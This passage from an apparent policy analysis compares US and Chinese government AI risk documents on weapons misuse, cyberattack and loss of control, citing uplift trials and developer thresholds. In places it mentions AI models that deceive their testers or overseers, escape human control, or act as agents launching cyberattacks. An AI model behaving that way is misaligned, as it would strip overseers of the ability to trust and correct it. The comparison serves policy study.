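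The later editions also offer little support for the claim. Computing power is not one of the three grading factors, although an assessor could use it as a rough guide to a system's level of intelligence. Neither SESEC's description of the five levels in Framework 2.0 nor Sheehan and Singer's account of the grading factors mentions a computing threshold. It would be surprising for both to leave out a number identical to the American one.

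A figure in Framework 3.0 would most likely be in Appendix 1, which covers the principles for grading risks. The state radio report on the third edition emphasises grading but does not mention a figure. GCSP's claim therefore remains unconfirmed, and without a quotation from the appendix it is too weak to support a proposal for a joint threshold. Even if the tier exists, it would show only that TC260 wants closer attention to large models.

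### Related policy texts

TC260 wrote Framework 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal that President Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), from the state research institute CAICT, highlights the Initiative's aim of making AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. The Initiative also calls for AI to stay under human control and for major countries to act prudently in developing military AI. It is a statement of principles, so it has no list of risks comparable to TC260's.

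China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in late July 2025, within days of the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan supports risk assessment and graded management in general terms. NIPP, a US defence think tank critical of Beijing, observes that the two governments addressed different audiences and reached opposite conclusions in their statements that month (NIPP 2026).

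Two domestic texts have more authority than the Framework but say much less about AI. The national emergency response plan, revised in early 2025, mentions AI safety among the matters officials must prepare for. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthening the monitoring, assessment and supervision of AI risks. The law is binding, but its AI article does not define a dangerous model or specify when a developer must stop.

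Geopolitechs argues that the CAC became reluctant to issue new binding laws after its rules on generative AI, and that it keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. TC260 also publishes narrower guidance, including TC260-005, a set of ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications, which it explains in an official interpretation (TC260, 2026).

The Framework's clearest influence on binding rules so far has been on the labelling of AI-generated content. Labels can help people recognise a faked video, but they do not affect whether a model can help someone make a weapon. China turns guidance into standards quickly, but this is therefore poor evidence that it will do the same for catastrophic risks. The planned grading standard would be a better test, particularly if it attached specific duties to the highest level.

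### Who is the Framework for?

An American negotiator can learn more from the list of risks if TC260 wrote it for Chinese regulators and companies, because the entries on catastrophic risk are then more likely to reflect what officials believe and plan to do. If TC260 wrote it mainly for foreigners, those entries may be there to make China look responsible.

Sheehan and Singer acknowledge some evidence that the framework was aimed at a foreign audience. Framework 1.0 was meant to build consensus among governments, the first two editions came with official English translations, and some passages call for international cooperation. State media also promoted the second edition as a global document, as in Lin's (2025) *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* in Science and Technology Daily.

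They nevertheless conclude that the main audience is domestic. Their best evidence is that TC260 began turning the first edition into Chinese standards soon after publication, which it had no need to do if the document was only for show. The timing of the second edition also supports their conclusion. TC260 released it during the domestic cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting the following week. China used the UN meetings to launch a different initiative, on spreading AI through other countries' economies.

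The third edition mostly fits this reading. TC260 again released it during the cybersecurity week, and officials explaining it to state media talked largely about company duties and compliance testing. But the edition also has an English translation, and its principles include a role for the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes. In 2025 Geopolitechs expected that organisation to represent China abroad while the CAC kept to its domestic system. TC260 has blurred that division by naming the organisation in a document guided by the CAC.

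In the week of the release, Beijing also called for global AI governance led by the United Nations, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026). *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal say in setting AI standards. A detailed framework of its own would help China gain that say, even if TC260 wrote it entirely for Chinese companies.

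NIPP suggests the more cynical motive that China, which it says is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to catch up. But Lee recounts that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated approach to slowing frontier development in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". That response is hard to reconcile with NIPP's argument, because a government that wanted to use safety talks to hold back its rivals would have had good reason to welcome the proposal.

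Documents written for a domestic audience do not necessarily put catastrophic risks first. Lee sees the main Chinese debate as one between control and speed, in which the Party wants companies to adopt AI quickly without weakening its hold on information and society. As evidence, Lee cites a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security, which included faked videos of senior leaders that might cause unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and better risk monitoring, but not slower development. Lee also thinks Chinese experts on frontier risks have much less institutional power than the security and industrial ministries.

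Sheehan and Singer's case is strong for the Framework as a whole but weaker for the new sentence on consensus norms. Chinese companies can act on the agent appendix by themselves, but norms for catastrophic risks need other countries to agree, so the new sentence is probably aimed at foreign governments. It is the passage closest to a halt trigger, but also the most likely to be diplomatic language.

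### The Chinese list by document

"Named" and "implied" mean the same as in the US table, and the cells add TC260's class of risk where one applies. "None reported" means accounts of the edition do not mention such an entry. The table omits the 2025 Action Plan, the emergency plan and the Cybersecurity Law because they refer to AI risks only in general terms.

| Document | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack using AI | Loss of control | Military AI |
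|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | Named (application) | Named (application) | Named (application) | Absent, apart from "cognitive warfare" |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Named (application) | Named (application) | Named (derivative) | None reported |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Biological risks named, according to Lee | Named (application) | Named (inherent and derivative) | None reported |

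## How much of the two lists is shared?

The US and Chinese governments have each named weapons misuse, AI cyberattacks and loss of control in at least one document, as the two tables above show. Researchers who compared the documents systematically found a good deal in common, mostly on everyday matters such as privacy, discrimination and reliability. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, makes the boldest claim of agreement on extreme risks, but its evidence is weaker.

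### More than 40 documents in two languages

Siddiqui and colleagues analysed more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the US and China, according to the literature review in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They read the documents in the original languages, which avoids the problem of translating words such as *anquan*. They worked from an adapted version of the AGORA archive and looked for agreement on which risks the documents recognise and how to govern AI.

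The areas of strong or moderate overlap included algorithmic transparency, system reliability, the involvement of many kinds of stakeholders, and the use of AI to improve safety. Only the first two are worries about AI, and neither is a catastrophic risk. A reliable model could still help someone make a nerve agent. The grades describe how closely the documents agree on a topic, not how dangerous either side thinks it is. The researchers wanted to find openings for cooperation between the two countries, and uncontroversial topics are more useful for that than as triggers for a halt.

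Their finding about AI companies is more relevant to a halt. American labs defined "dangerous capabilities" in their safety frameworks and tested for them, while Chinese labs acknowledged such tests but had not systematically adopted them. At least one Chinese developer has since moved closer to American practice. According to GCSP, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with the safety organisation Concordia AI, requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release. This requirement does not apply to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

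The study came out in May 2025, a few months after Trump revoked Biden's order. It therefore does not cover the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, or Framework 2.0, released that September.

Wasil and Durgin, whose work the same literature review mentions, compiled public statements on extreme AI risks by leaders in both countries. They found people on each side who worried about AI escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Their collection doesn't establish how common these views are or whether they shape policy.

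### The 314 risks of AIR 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), an earlier and more detailed comparison, built a taxonomy from eight government policies and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read the documents line by line, recorded each risk mentioned, and merged entries that differed only in wording. They then grouped the resulting 314 specific risks from the bottom up into 45 categories, 16 larger groups and four broad classes. They did the coding by hand because a language model might have invented something.

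Five of the government documents are Chinese, two are from the European Union, and one, Biden's order, is American. The five are rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, ethics reviews and generative AI, plus a security standard for generative AI services. The Chinese documents cover 23 of the 45 categories. The paper gives two figures for Biden's order, 16 in the text and 20 in a diagram caption.

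It also says that the EU, the United States and China share seven categories, but then lists ten:

- automated decision-making
- unsafe operation of autonomous systems
- advice in heavily regulated industries, such as medicine and law
- unfair market practices
- misrepresentation
- violations of specific rights
- privacy violations
- types of sensitive data
- discrimination
- other unlawful activities

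This list includes only categories that appear in all three jurisdictions, so it would leave out any that only the US and China share. The researchers found that the finer details within the shared categories often matched too. For example, all three jurisdictions raise concerns about bias, errors and a lack of human oversight in automated decisions.

The item on the list closest to a catastrophic risk is the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. It resembles loss of control, but its Chinese source is a clause about using generative AI where mistakes could do serious harm, including in automated control systems, medical information services and critical infrastructure. The danger in these cases is that people rely on an unreliable chatbot to run something like a power station. Banning such uses would not solve the separate problem of a model that deceives its testers.

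CBRN weapons do not appear among the ten, although Biden's order names them. This probably reflects the choice of documents more than Chinese indifference. The researchers looked for government policies with at least some binding restrictions, and China's binding AI rules are mostly about content. Its official warnings about weapons are in TC260's voluntary Framework, whose first edition came out a few months after the researchers finished. They also excluded company policies for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, because they wanted to compare legal prohibitions on users. Both choices were reasonable for a study of everyday regulation, but they left out much of the material on catastrophic risk.

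The coding also seems to have missed a danger named in Biden's order. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions automated cyberattacks, but the paper's summary of the larger risk groups the order covers has no entry for security risks. AIR 2024 is therefore good evidence that the two governments share many ordinary concerns, but poor evidence about whether they share catastrophic ones.

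### Four extreme risks

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, makes a much stronger claim. Its 90-page report, *The Essential Convergence* (2026), covers the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The launch announcement, ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026), lists four extreme risks that are receiving more attention across these jurisdictions:

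- offensive cyber capabilities
- biological and chemical threats
- large-scale manipulation of information
- loss of human control over highly autonomous systems

The group drew the list from "policy frameworks and scientific warnings worldwide", according to ICT4Peace's account of the launch. Combining the two makes agreement between governments look stronger than it is, because a risk can appear to be shared when a country's scientists have warned of it but its official documents don't mention it. The report's table of contents lists no chapter on how the group selected or coded its sources.

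GCSP's article on the report cites evidence including Chinese and Emirati frameworks, laws in Brazil and South Korea, and bills in the US Congress. This evidence shows that governments are working on frontier AI, but not that each recognises all four dangers. The article lists the risks under a heading that calls them undisputed, but then describes the fourth as the most debated.

Weapons and cyberattack appear in both the American and Chinese texts, at least as headings. Loss of control is less clearly shared because American documents name it less consistently. Manipulation is the least shared. NIST's profile includes "information integrity", but the Action Plan calls for NIST to delete references to misinformation from its main framework. Neither of the 2026 House texts lists mass persuasion among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

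A very similar list already existed in Europe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Strategic Foresight Group may have reached its list independently, but the resemblance makes it just as likely that the group started with familiar headings and looked for signs of them elsewhere.

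The group also had a stake in finding agreement. Since January 2025 it has been running a process with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, to develop "convergence" among countries with strong AI capabilities, as it explains in *Existential Risks* (2026). GCSP is not independent of the group either, because it co-chaired an earlier dialogue with the group and co-hosted the launch. The claim may still be true, but these ties are a reason to want quotations from the official texts.

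The report is more cautious than some of its publicity. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) quotes or summarises passages in which the group accepts that some countries avoid discussing extreme risks, and that governance is becoming more varied instead of converging on a single model. The group uses "convergence" to mean minimum safeguards that different national systems could share.

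The proposed compact is also narrower than the list, as it is meant to prevent only two outcomes: AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that leads to irreversible loss of human control. It leaves out manipulation, the risk of the four on which the US and China have the least common ground. It also has no separate heading for cyberattack, although officials in both countries name it about as consistently as they name weapons. The group's other proposal, a shared computing threshold, would identify large models but not which dangers matter.

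### Risks that only one side lists, or that they define in opposite ways

Political content is the clearest difference. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services that can influence public opinion to undergo security assessments and follow "core socialist values", according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). AIR 2024 found that no government document outside China mentioned disrupting social order, a category that includes subverting state authority and damaging state interests. Of the nine developers in the study, only DeepSeek and Baidu had policies that covered this category, and only they officially served mainland China.

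American officials have the opposite worry. The AI Action Plan calls for federal agencies to buy language models only from developers that keep them free of top-down ideological bias. It also directs CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions or censor their answers. A chatbot's refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown would count as safe behavior under the Chinese rules but would count against it in the American study. No model could satisfy both governments on this point, even though a researcher categorizing the policies could file both under "harmful content" or "value alignment" and record an overlap.

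The same disagreement affects entries that look purely technical. Both countries worry about attackers who bypass a model's safeguards. In Framework 3.0, TC260 describes the result as a model that outputs "illegal information" (违法信息), which in China can include banned political speech as well as instructions for making a bomb. An American tester and a Chinese tester could use the same attack to look for different failures.

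The two sides also disagree about supply chains. TC260 lists export controls by "certain countries" (个别国家) as a risk, while the US government sees its controls on advanced chips as a way to reduce the danger from Chinese AI. A joint list could include supply chains only if one side gave up its position.

Framework 3.0 also has an entry on closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. TC260 complains that the developer alone designs the safety rules, that outsiders struggle to audit them and that users cannot adjust them. The complaint suits Chinese industry, because the leading American models are mostly closed and China's best-known models are mostly open. But TC260 criticises open models in the same entry, and American researchers also complain about how little they can see inside closed systems. Negotiators could probably accept this difference of emphasis.

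Some risks listed by only one country are later listed by the other. AIR 2024 found that only the United States listed harm to workers, because Biden's order warned against undermining their rights, worsening their jobs, monitoring them excessively and causing harmful disruption to the labour force. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That September, TC260 added job losses to its Framework as a derivative risk. A researcher repeating the comparison today might well find the category on the Chinese side.

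### The limits of counting

The largest attempt to count risks in AI policy is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's mapping of the AGORA archive. The project scored more than 1,000 documents on 24 kinds of risk, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). A score of 1 means that a document does not mention the risk, and 2 means that it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences. Good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description.

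These scores measure the amount of text, which is a poor guide to priority. Biden's order would probably score 2 on models that evade human control, because it dealt with them in one clause of a definition. Yet that definition helped determine which companies had to report to the government, and few passages in the order put a heavier duty on developers. The scores could also overstate a risk's priority in Framework 3.0, because TC260 can write a long passage about it without requiring companies to do anything.

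The archive is also a poor sample for comparing the two countries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that most of the documents are American, in English and only proposed. The risks the archive covers most, including security vulnerabilities, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency, mainly reflect what American legislators write about. A risk that appears in hundreds of US bills and one TC260 framework would look like an American concern, even if Chinese officials cared about it just as much.

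Language models did the scoring. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six of the more than 950 documents it later mapped. "Governance failure" ranked among the most-covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative discarded that result because the model had not interpreted the term well enough.

AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* records the first edition as "enacted" on 1 September 2024, although it is voluntary guidance. Anyone who filtered the archive for enacted documents could therefore group the Framework with American statutes. The entry's short summary mentions principles, cooperation and safety guidelines but not weapons or uncontrollable AI, so a reader who relied on it would miss the Framework's catastrophic risks.

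A better scale would distinguish between mentioning a risk and enforcing rules against it. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post, scores 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on how they treat 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for enforceable provisions. The average score is 0.64. The scores are one person's judgement, but the low average is consistent with the American and Chinese documents, which name far more dangers than they require anyone to prevent.

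Broad categories can combine harms that need different remedies. The Strategic Foresight Group's cyber heading covers both automated hacking and the use of AI in nuclear early-warning systems, where a government could make a rushed decision without any hacker being involved. AIR 2024 warns that agreement on its broader categories may be superficial, so it divides them into 314 specific risks. Even this more detailed list doesn't record how severe a harm must be or what a developer must do about it.

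Documents change faster than researchers can code them. *Bounding the Black Box*, from April 2026, says NIST's generative AI profile lists thirteen risks and more than 400 suggested actions. The final profile has twelve risks and just over 200 actions, so the larger figures probably come from a draft. All three US-China comparisons also predate Framework 3.0, in which TC260 updated its classification of risks, according to 新华网, so they don't cover its new entries on AI agents that launch cyberattacks on their own. They also don't cover the FRONTIER Act of late July.

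## Do both governments fear the same weapons misuse?

Both governments fear that AI will help an amateur or a terrorist make a biological or chemical weapon. Their descriptions are similar, and in one place almost identical. They differ more over which part of an AI system is dangerous and what developers should do about it. Neither government deals well with the risk from state weapons laboratories or from models that anyone can download.

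### A borrowed sentence

In October 2023, Biden's order described models that make it substantially easier for non-experts "to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. Less than a year later, in Framework 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need "to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The four verbs are the same and come in the same order. TC260's next clause, on cyber weapons, follows the next clause of Biden's order just as closely. The Chinese drafters almost certainly consulted the American text.

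The shared wording helps negotiators because both sides have already officially named the same harm, the same kind of user and the same feature of the model. But it is weaker evidence of what Chinese officials feared in 2024, since drafters can borrow a sentence without sharing the fear it describes.

By Framework 2.0, TC260 was using its own wording. Jiang quotes an entry on "loss of control" over knowledge of these weapons and the ability to make them. Here the phrase means the spread of weapons knowledge, not a model escaping its operators. The framework now names extremists and terrorists as the likely users. It also adds a harm that the American texts do not mention, damage to "existing control regimes", which presumably means the treaties and export controls that limit such weapons.

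There is less evidence about the third edition. On 15 September 2026, the day after its release, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry how it assessed the risk that AI could help make biological weapons. According to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026), the spokesman Guo Jiakun promised to guard against misuse in general and pointed to Framework 3.0, without mentioning biology or weapons. The ministry evidently treats the Framework as China's answer to such questions, but his reply is weaker evidence than specific wording about biological weapons would be.

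A few days earlier, China's AI regulator had flagged risks from AI in biology, according to a 10 September report in the newsletter AI Safety in China (2026). Lee's claim about biological risks may well refer to this warning instead of Framework 3.0, so the comparison below stops at Framework 2.0.

| Document | Weapons | Feared user | Knowledge or practical ability | Part of the system | Remedy |
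|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | CBRN | Non-experts | Practical ability | The whole model, with a lower computing threshold for models trained on biological sequences | Reports to the government, federal testing tools, DNA screening |
| NIST AI 600-1 (2024) | CBRN and other dangerous agents | Malicious actors, especially those without scientific training | Both | Language models and biological design tools | Voluntary testing and monitoring |
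| AI Action Plan (2025) | CBRN and explosives | Malicious actors and foreign adversaries | Practical ability | Frontier models | Testing by CAISI, DNA screening |
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles | Non-experts | Practical ability | Training data | Data exclusion, fewer features, tracing of end use |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles | Extremists and terrorists | Both | Training data and retrieval tools | Data exclusion |

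### Who the user is and what the model gives them

Most of these documents describe misuse by a person or small group without a state's resources. Chinese scholars have concentrated on the same kind of actor. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, examines misuse by terrorist organisations and international criminal gangs, and includes a chapter on whether China and the United States can curb it.

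The AI Action Plan is the exception. It warns that foreign adversaries will likely soon have models with risks similar to those in American frontier models. China is plainly one of those adversaries, so the American fear is partly a fear of China.

The two sides also give different accounts of how a model could help someone build a weapon. In its generative AI profile, NIST accepts that much of the relevant knowledge is already public and cites research from before mid-2024 that found language models gave little help beyond a search engine. It also notes that making a chemical or biological agent still takes expertise, materials and equipment. In Framework 2.0, TC260 explains that broad training data may include the basics of these weapons, and that some systems add retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up outside documents and passes them to the model before it answers.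 A terrorist could use the model's knowledge and the retrieved documents to learn how to design a weapon, and then build it.

NIST's profile also warns that biological design tools, which are specialised models that propose new proteins or genetic sequences, may offer design help beyond what a language model can give. The closest concern in TC260's Framework 2.0 falls under scientific ethics. Sheehan and Singer describe it as a warning that AI will make biological information more widely accessible. The same protein-design model could therefore be classed as a weapons risk in Washington and a research ethics issue in Beijing.

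### Removing the knowledge or testing the model

TC260's main remedy in Framework 1.0 was to keep weapons data out of training, and Sheehan and Singer find the same advice in 2.0. Users can't trick a model into revealing something it never learned. In 1.0, TC260 also advised developers to remove features that people might abuse and to keep each service within a preset scope.

Developers probably can't exclude dual-use knowledge from training data completely. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 perhaps the most detailed Chinese acknowledgment that modern AI training inevitably takes in such knowledge. For example, a paper on how a virus enters human cells is useful to both a vaccine designer and an attacker. Removing every such paper would make a model safer but much worse at medicine.

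Partial exclusion works to some extent. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Data exclusion does little about this danger, which TC260 had identified in its passage on retrieval.

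Chinese developers already have experience filtering training data for political content. The draft of China's national standard for generative AI training data, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), treats the control of such content as part of data safety. Regulators could add weapons data to a standard like this fairly easily, though they would need experts to identify the dangerous data.

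American officials prefer to test the finished model. Testing can catch an ability that a model has worked out from ordinary science, which a data filter would miss. But by then the dangerous model already exists, and someone could steal it. The most realistic tests also contain sensitive information about weapons, so neither government would be keen to show its tests to the other.

DNA screening works later, when someone orders the physical material. The Action Plan calls for enforcing screening instead of trusting suppliers' voluntary assurances. It also calls for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, so that a buyer turned away by one company can't go to another. But a private buyer without federal funding could still look for a careless supplier.

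TC260 did not include DNA screening among its remedies for weapons misuse in Framework 1.0. The omission is poor evidence about Chinese biosecurity policy, because TC260 is a cybersecurity committee and orders for synthetic DNA are outside its field.

### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, beyond what other available tools provide. Suppose 10 in 100 people complete a laboratory task with only the internet, and 15 in 100 complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. A model can pass a difficult biology exam and still provide little uplift if a search engine would have given the same answers.

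Researchers measure uplift with a randomised trial. They assign people to groups by chance and give every group the same tasks and amount of time. Ideally, the assessors don't know which group each person was in.

Hong and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in a real laboratory between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices either to use language models or to rely on the internet. The trial had five tasks that together imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

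The models made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed the core tasks. About 5.2% of the model group succeeded, against 6.6% of the internet group, a total of only nine people. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

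With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, researchers would need more than 600 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The hypothetical halt trigger described at the start of this comparison depended on a trial finding significant uplift, so a government that wanted to avoid a halt could run a small trial and truthfully report that it had found none.

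Studies of computer-based tasks have found much more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on problems relevant to biosecurity as those with only the internet. The contrast suggests that in 2025 novices lacked practical skill more than information. If so, NIST was right to stress expertise and equipment, and removing knowledge from training data would have been less useful than controlling materials.

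That may no longer hold, because the models in Hong's trial were more than a year old by December 2026 and current ones are far more capable. Although the trial is good evidence about novices in the summer of 2025, it is a poor guide to what they could do today.

### Where developers draw the line

Companies can't run a large laboratory trial for every new model, so they set thresholds and judge whether a model has reached them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with published safety policies. In its original 2024 review, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons. None of the twelve developers is Chinese, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI agreed to publish such a policy around the time of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

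American developers differ on which weapons their safety frameworks cover. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 covers AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has a chemical and biological category but none for nuclear or radiological weapons.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

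Anthropic did not stop training when a model reached the lower threshold, as its November releases show. If Washington and Beijing based a halt trigger on help with known weapons, at least one American company would already have met it. A trigger based on novel weapons would allow more development but be much harder to test. Researchers can check a model's advice on a known agent against published methods, but they have no such reference for a weapon that doesn't exist.

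Chinese models have also become more dangerous by one measure. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI, which tracks them alongside foreign models, reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The indices cover more than weapons, so the rise doesn't show how much any Chinese model would help someone trying to grow a pathogen.

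### A state laboratory with the same model

Trained virologists in a military laboratory who used a frontier model to make a pathogen more contagious could do far more harm than an amateur with the same model. They are neither the non-experts in Biden's order and Framework 1.0 nor the terrorists in Framework 2.0. The Action Plan's phrase about foreign adversaries would cover them only if the laboratory belonged to another country.

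A trial with novices would not detect this danger, because an expert might gain nothing from instructions for growing cells but a great deal from a new protein design. An essay in TIME similarly criticises AI companies for concentrating on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglecting states and organised terrorist groups.

Neither government could openly defend a biological weapons laboratory, because both have joined the Biological Weapons Convention. But the treaty has no inspection system, and the US State Department has repeatedly questioned China's compliance. A joint category that included state laboratories would immediately cause a dispute about inspections. If the two governments want an agreement on weapons misuse, they will probably have to limit it to non-state users and leave out state laboratories, which may be more dangerous.

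### An open-weight model that nobody can recall

TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy. If testers discovered a month after release that such a model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, neither government could withdraw it.

Most of the official remedies fail once people can run a model on their own computers. The developer can't trace how they use it, so TC260's 2024 advice would not help. CAISI's tests would help only if officials could act on the results before release. Excluding dangerous data from training works better, because removing the safety mechanisms doesn't add the missing knowledge, although a user could still connect the model to a library of dangerous papers. DNA screening would also still work after release, but only against biological weapons that need synthetic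 DNA.

Staged release partly addresses the worry about weapons misuse, since it gives testers time before everyone can download the weights. AI Safety in China reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI, in September 2026. Neither government wants to give up open models. The Action Plan encourages American companies to release them, and they are one of Chinese industry's main strengths. Both governments therefore have a reason not to act on their shared worry about weapons misuse.

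### How close is the overlap for each weapon?

The two governments' fears match most closely on biological weapons. Officials on both sides have described the same harm, and the amateurs described in American texts overlap heavily with the terrorists described in Chinese ones. Biology also has the best evidence on whether and how much AI helps people build weapons. The main disagreement is over specialised design tools, which the Chinese standards committee TC260 has not clearly treated as a weapons risk.

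The two governments' wording on chemical weapons overlaps nearly as closely, and on the Chinese side a more senior document supports it. China's official arms control white paper of November 2025 flags risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals but does not address AI's role in other CBRN weapons, according to AI Safety in China. A joint test would need separate tasks and thresholds for chemical and biological weapons because, as the TIME essay points out, the technical steps for a chemical weapon such as sarin differ from those for a virus that spreads between people.

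Both governments name nuclear weapons, but their agreement is limited. They can agree that terrorists should not have them, but each keeps its own arsenal and would reject any rule that treated its own weapons scientists as misusers of AI. A terrorist's main obstacle is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which a language model can't provide. Much of the knowledge needed to design a weapon is secret, so a joint test of what a model knows could reveal some of it.

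Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, appear only in the American documents. TC260 may consider them covered by "nuclear", but it does not say so. The Action Plan also lists explosives, which TC260's entry on weapons omits. However, Framework 1.0 has a separate entry on crime that includes terrorism and the teaching of criminal techniques, which would cover a bomb-making guide. The Chinese government therefore probably shares the concern about explosives but treats it as a policing matter.

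Only the Chinese documents name missiles. TC260 listed them under "dual-use items and technologies", a phrase from export control, and may have followed the categories that Chinese trade officials use. The United States also restricts missile technology, so it would have little reason to object to the addition. But an amateur is much less likely to build a ballistic missile than to grow a pathogen, so a trial with novices would be a poor way to measure the missile risk.

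## Do both governments mean the same thing by loss of control?

They mean much the same thing when they describe an AI model that deceives the people overseeing it, as officials in both countries have done. But the Chinese term *shikong* (失控) also covers weapons knowledge reaching people who would misuse it and a single robot's malfunction, and American texts differ on how serious an event must be to count. TC260's current Framework is not binding, but it describes the danger in more detail than the AI Action Plan or NIST's guidance does.

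### Three degrees of lost control

A scale that belongs to neither government makes the wording easier to compare. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models can deceive people, reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments and drew 12 scenarios from them. It rated each by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) then divides loss of control into three degrees:

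- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but less economic damage than US officials require before they treat an event as a national one.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

A delivery company's AI agent that reroutes vans without permission would be a deviation. If an agent spread through the computers of a national electricity grid and engineers needed weeks to remove it, that would be bounded loss of control. Only the second and third degrees can be catastrophic in this comparison's sense. In the full study for Apollo, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) warn against treating the boundaries between degrees as exact.

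They also found that the English phrase "loss of control" has no settled meaning. In American road safety documents it can refer to a car that turns away from the driver's intended path, and in drug regulation to an infection that spreads unchecked. Definitions for AI differ on whether people could regain control. The International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path back to control, while the EU's code of practice does not imply that the loss is permanent.

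### Three uses of *shikong*

The Chinese term is at least as loose. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), written by the military law scholar Li Qiang for the university's security studies centre, finds no established definition of *shikong* in Chinese writing on AI. Li proposes defining an AI system as out of control if it fails to pursue the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition would cover almost any serious software fault, even one an engineer could fix in a minute. The second is much closer to what American researchers usually fear.

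Chinese official documents use "loss of control" in three ways. The first, in Framework 2.0, is the spread of weapons knowledge. The model may be doing exactly what its user asks, and an American official would call this weapons misuse. Apollo's scale doesn't cover it because the scale's scenarios start with a malfunctioning AI system.

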